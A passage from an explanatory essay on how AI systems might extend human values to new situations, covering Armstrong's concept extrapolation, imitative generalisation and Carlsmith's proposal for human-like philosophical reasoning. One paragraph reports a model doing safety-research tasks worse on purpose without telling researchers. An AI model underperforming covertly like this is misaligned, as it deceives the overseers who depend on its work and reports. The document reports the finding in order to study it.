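- Naive generalisation applies the existing categories further, as when a classifier that learned to detect snow calls every husky on snow a wolf.
- Guided generalisation relies on people to notice such errors and correct them.
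- Explicit generalisation gives the system its own method of extending concepts, so that human oversight helps but the system doesn't depend on it.

He thinks AI alignment needs the explicit kind. In guided generalisation, people supply the verdicts the system failed to reach, and he sees no reason to expect it to learn to reach them before it learns to hide its failures. A more capable system might work out what people would want, but this won't help if it has different goals. *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that an explicit method could be part of an AI's goals from the start. It divides the work into recognising that a situation is new in a way that bears on values, working out which features should decide it, and reaching a decision that people can help improve.

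The first component would be useful on its own, since an AI that stopped and asked at the right moments would avoid many mistakes. But new situations are common, and most are new in harmless ways. An assistant that asked for guidance whenever an envelope had an unfamiliar colour would be useless. To tell harmless novelty from important novelty, an AI needs some idea of which differences people care about. This is the same circularity that arises in treating like cases alike. Disagreement between several classifiers is one possible warning sign, but only if at least one of them has learned the feature that matters.

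Armstrong's long-term aim is what he calls a pre-aligned AI, whose moral concepts stay attached to its empirical ones. It begins with a simple moral concept of a human being and a simple empirical one. As it learns more about the world, it keeps looking for the mix of empirical concepts that best extends the moral one. If a fraudster asked such an AI to write phishing emails and presented the job as copy-editing, Armstrong expects that it would refuse once it knew enough to realise the emails go to real people. The fraudster would therefore have to keep the AI ignorant, which would also keep it weak. The proposal depends on what "best extends" means, because an AI could know a great deal about simulated brains and still have several ways to attach "human being" to them.

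Armstrong says openly that he expects the programme to make AI more capable as well as better aligned, which is a drawback. To extend "smiling" to "happiness", an AI has to learn how facial expressions, hormones and reports of happiness are connected and what could break the connections. The same skill would help it pursue any other goal. He would prefer to do the research early, while systems are easier to control, and leans towards doing it in a company. Aligned AI, the firm behind his earlier work, partly funded the research on ACE, which has a patent pending.

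### Strong generalisation and the models of late 2026

Armstrong also claims that language models lack "strong generalisation", the mix of abilities that lets people work and plan in novel situations without losing track of what is going on. He says models recombine a vast amount of training data and pass benchmarks by using the simplest pattern that works, but can't carry this performance over to the real world. Ord had already made a related claim in 2024. He had seen no examples of such models producing new results in mathematics or science, and attributed this to their limited ability to hyperpolate.

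Later results are strong evidence against both claims where capability is concerned. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis from December 2026, reports that AI results helped to resolve 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months. Models could not have copied those proofs from their training data. AI has also progressed on tasks without tidy answers. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The model still fell short on more than half of the projects, but the improvement is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's view that AI is about where it was in 2022.

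His case is stronger for values, because a mathematician's AI can use a proof checker to find its mistakes, while extensions of values have no comparable outside test. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some training does carry over. For example, training Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas improved its own conduct. So models can extend values to unfamiliar situations, but developers can't yet rely on them to do so.

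Armstrong's own test is less convincing. In an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described a similar scene to Claude without mentioning a bird. A scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude answered that the fellow was plainly human and recognised the similarity to the Plato story, but did not suggest that the fellow might be a chicken. Armstrong concludes that models are good at weighing concepts but bad at detecting when a description omits the important one.

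A reader objected that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, while Claude saw only a few words. Many people who read the same words would probably also picture a person, and Armstrong admits that his prompt was misleading. The skill he describes matters because someone who wants an AI's approval can describe slavery in terms that suit a loving relationship. But a single trick question without a human comparison provides little evidence of how skilled models are at this.

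Another reader argued that models inherit human values from human writing, so their values should extend about as far as people's do. The models would become uncertain roughly where people would have to stop and think. This may fairly describe a model before later training changes it, but human writing contains many incompatible ways of extending a concept. Armstrong thinks the programme would be more urgent if his claim about language models were wrong and they did generalise strongly, because AI would then soon be powerful whether or not anyone had worked out how to extend its values.

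### Hypotheses that people can read

In imitative generalisation, which Paul Christiano proposed and Beth Barnes explained in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021), people do the generalising from old cases to new ones. A computer searches for a written hypothesis that would help people predict the labels they already have. People then read the hypothesis and use it to judge new cases.

The standard example is a classifier for breeds of dog. In the labelled photographs, every husky is on snow, but in the new ones huskies also appear on grass. An ordinary classifier may learn to detect snow. A person who reads "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf" can recognise one anywhere, and would regard "a husky is any dog on snow" as an unlikely account of a breed. The search looks for the hypothesis

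$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

where $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the hypothesis $z$ before they see the labels. $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability they would give to label $y$ for photograph $x$ if they believed $z$, and $D$ is the set of labelled photographs. People can't rate every hypothesis that the search comes across, so one model learns to imitate their ratings of plausibility and another learns to imitate their predictions. After the search, people use the winning hypothesis to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns from those labels. The method aims to use each model only on the kind of case it trained on.

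Suppose there are 100 labelled photographs. People who use the snow rule give the right label a probability of 0.99 each time, and people who use the description of the dog give it 0.95. The snow rule's log score is then higher by $100 \times (\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.95)$, or about 4.1. If people think the snow rule is 1,000 times less plausible than the description, its score falls by $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, and the description scores higher. With 168 photographs or more, the snow rule scores higher despite being less plausible, so more data of the same kind makes the result worse. A longer hypothesis can solve this: "huskies look like wolves, and whoever took these photographs found all of theirs on snow". It fits as well as the snow rule, people would find it believable, and it wouldn't mislead them about a husky on grass.

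The plausibility term serves the same purpose as a similarity metric in other learners. In the diary example, "reading is allowed if the friend has agreed" and "reading is allowed if the friend understood and agreed" fit the four labelled acts equally well, so the objective favours whichever rule people find more plausible. People don't have to list features in advance, since the search can find rules that use features they had not thought of, such as understanding, but they do have to recognise a good rule when they see it.

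This becomes difficult when the hypothesis is large. A few sentences are enough for huskies, but a hypothesis containing everything a capable model knows about medicine might be far too long to read. At 250 words a minute, a billion words would take someone more than seven years without a break. One suggestion is to let $z$ include neural networks and have AI assistants help people examine it piece by piece, for example by debating whether a particular part is right. But rules that are each plausible can have absurd consequences together. The search also favours whatever scores highly under the model of people's judgements, which may include text that is persuasive but wrong. Keeping the hypothesis short enough to read would let people judge it, but may leave out knowledge that matters for the new cases.

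### Reasoning that people would endorse

Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) gives the AI a larger role. He regards extending concepts to unfamiliar cases as a philosophical task, and wants AIs to do it through reasoning that people would endorse on reflection. Suppose a hospital can run a working copy of a patient's brain, and the patient has agreed to experiments on "my brain". Without needing anyone to label the case first, an AI that reasoned this way would ask why her agreement matters, whether the copy can suffer or refuse, and whether she is more like its owner or its guardian. Its answer would be good if people who thought the matter through would accept how the AI reached it.

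Carlsmith distinguishes being able to reason like this from being disposed to do so. The ability may come largely with general capability, because a model that predicts human writing well has to predict how people argue. Even Armstrong accepts that language models are good at discussing how different value systems would apply to a case. But a model could write an excellent essay about the copied brain when asked, and still use none of that reasoning when it runs the laboratory's schedule.

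A model that can discuss honesty in the abstract may still not apply it to its own objections. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks that researchers described as safety research, and about 16% on matching tasks that they described as capabilities research. The model did not tell them that it was doing worse work. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, so it may have been extending its values to tasks that its training never covered. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Doing the work badly without saying so is much harder to defend.

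The standard of reflection also needs a normative assumption about the conditions under which people's conclusions count. Without one, an AI that argues better than people do might lead them to endorse almost anything about the copied brain.

Developers also can't train on the cases that matter most, because nobody has yet reflected on them. They can train on older questions that people have long argued about, and hope that the AI reasons the same way about new ones. To test this, they could withhold a dispute that people have since settled, such as the one about aircraft, and see whether the AI reaches a conclusion that people accept. Modern law books include the outcome of that dispute, so the test would need a model trained only on texts that predate the settlement.

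### What people still have to supply

All three responses need judgements from people, but at different points.

| Approach | What people supply | What else affects the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Concept extrapolation, as in ACE | Labels for familiar cases and for a few disputed new ones | The network's inductive bias, the unlabelled cases and the assumed share of disputes |
| Imitative generalisation | Judgements of how plausible a hypothesis is, and of what follows from it | How the computer searches, and how AI assistants present long hypotheses |
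| Human-like philosophy | A standard for good reasoning, and examples of it | Whether training makes the AI reason that way when it acts |

If an AI had needed a rule for aircraft in 1903, it would have had only judgements about land to learn from. Under concept extrapolation, it might have formed one classifier that classed every flight over private land as forbidden and another that classed only landing as forbidden, then asked people about a few flights. The first would have wrongly forbidden high flights, and the second would have wrongly allowed military aircraft to fly over at 83 feet. To get both cases right, the AI would have needed a third classifier, based on something like noise or frightened animals. Imitative generalisation could have found the hypothesis that ownership protects the use of land. This hypothesis explains many verdicts about fences and footpaths, and people would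 have found it plausible and could have applied it to low and high flights themselves. An AI of the kind Carlsmith describes would have had to reach that idea by reasoning and act on it, perhaps before anyone had asked.

Judging a rule or a way of reasoning covers far more cases than labelling a single flight, so people have fewer judgements to make, but each mistake affects more cases. Someone who accepts a bad principle of ownership misjudges every flight it covers, whereas a wrong label affects only one flight or, at worst, leads to the wrong choice between two classifiers. A cautious developer could combine the methods by having an AI propose principles and then asking people about the cases where those principles conflict.

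*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for asking how many requirements people have to supply before a learner does well on others in the same family. It treats each requirement that people state as a proxy for what they want, with its own measure of error, source of cases and limit on acceptable error. People still have to specify meaningful requirements, and the framework's guarantees depend on assumptions that connect the proxies the learner has seen with the others. Rules about fences, wells and overhanging branches could support a guarantee about aircraft only if someone had good reason to put flying in the same family.
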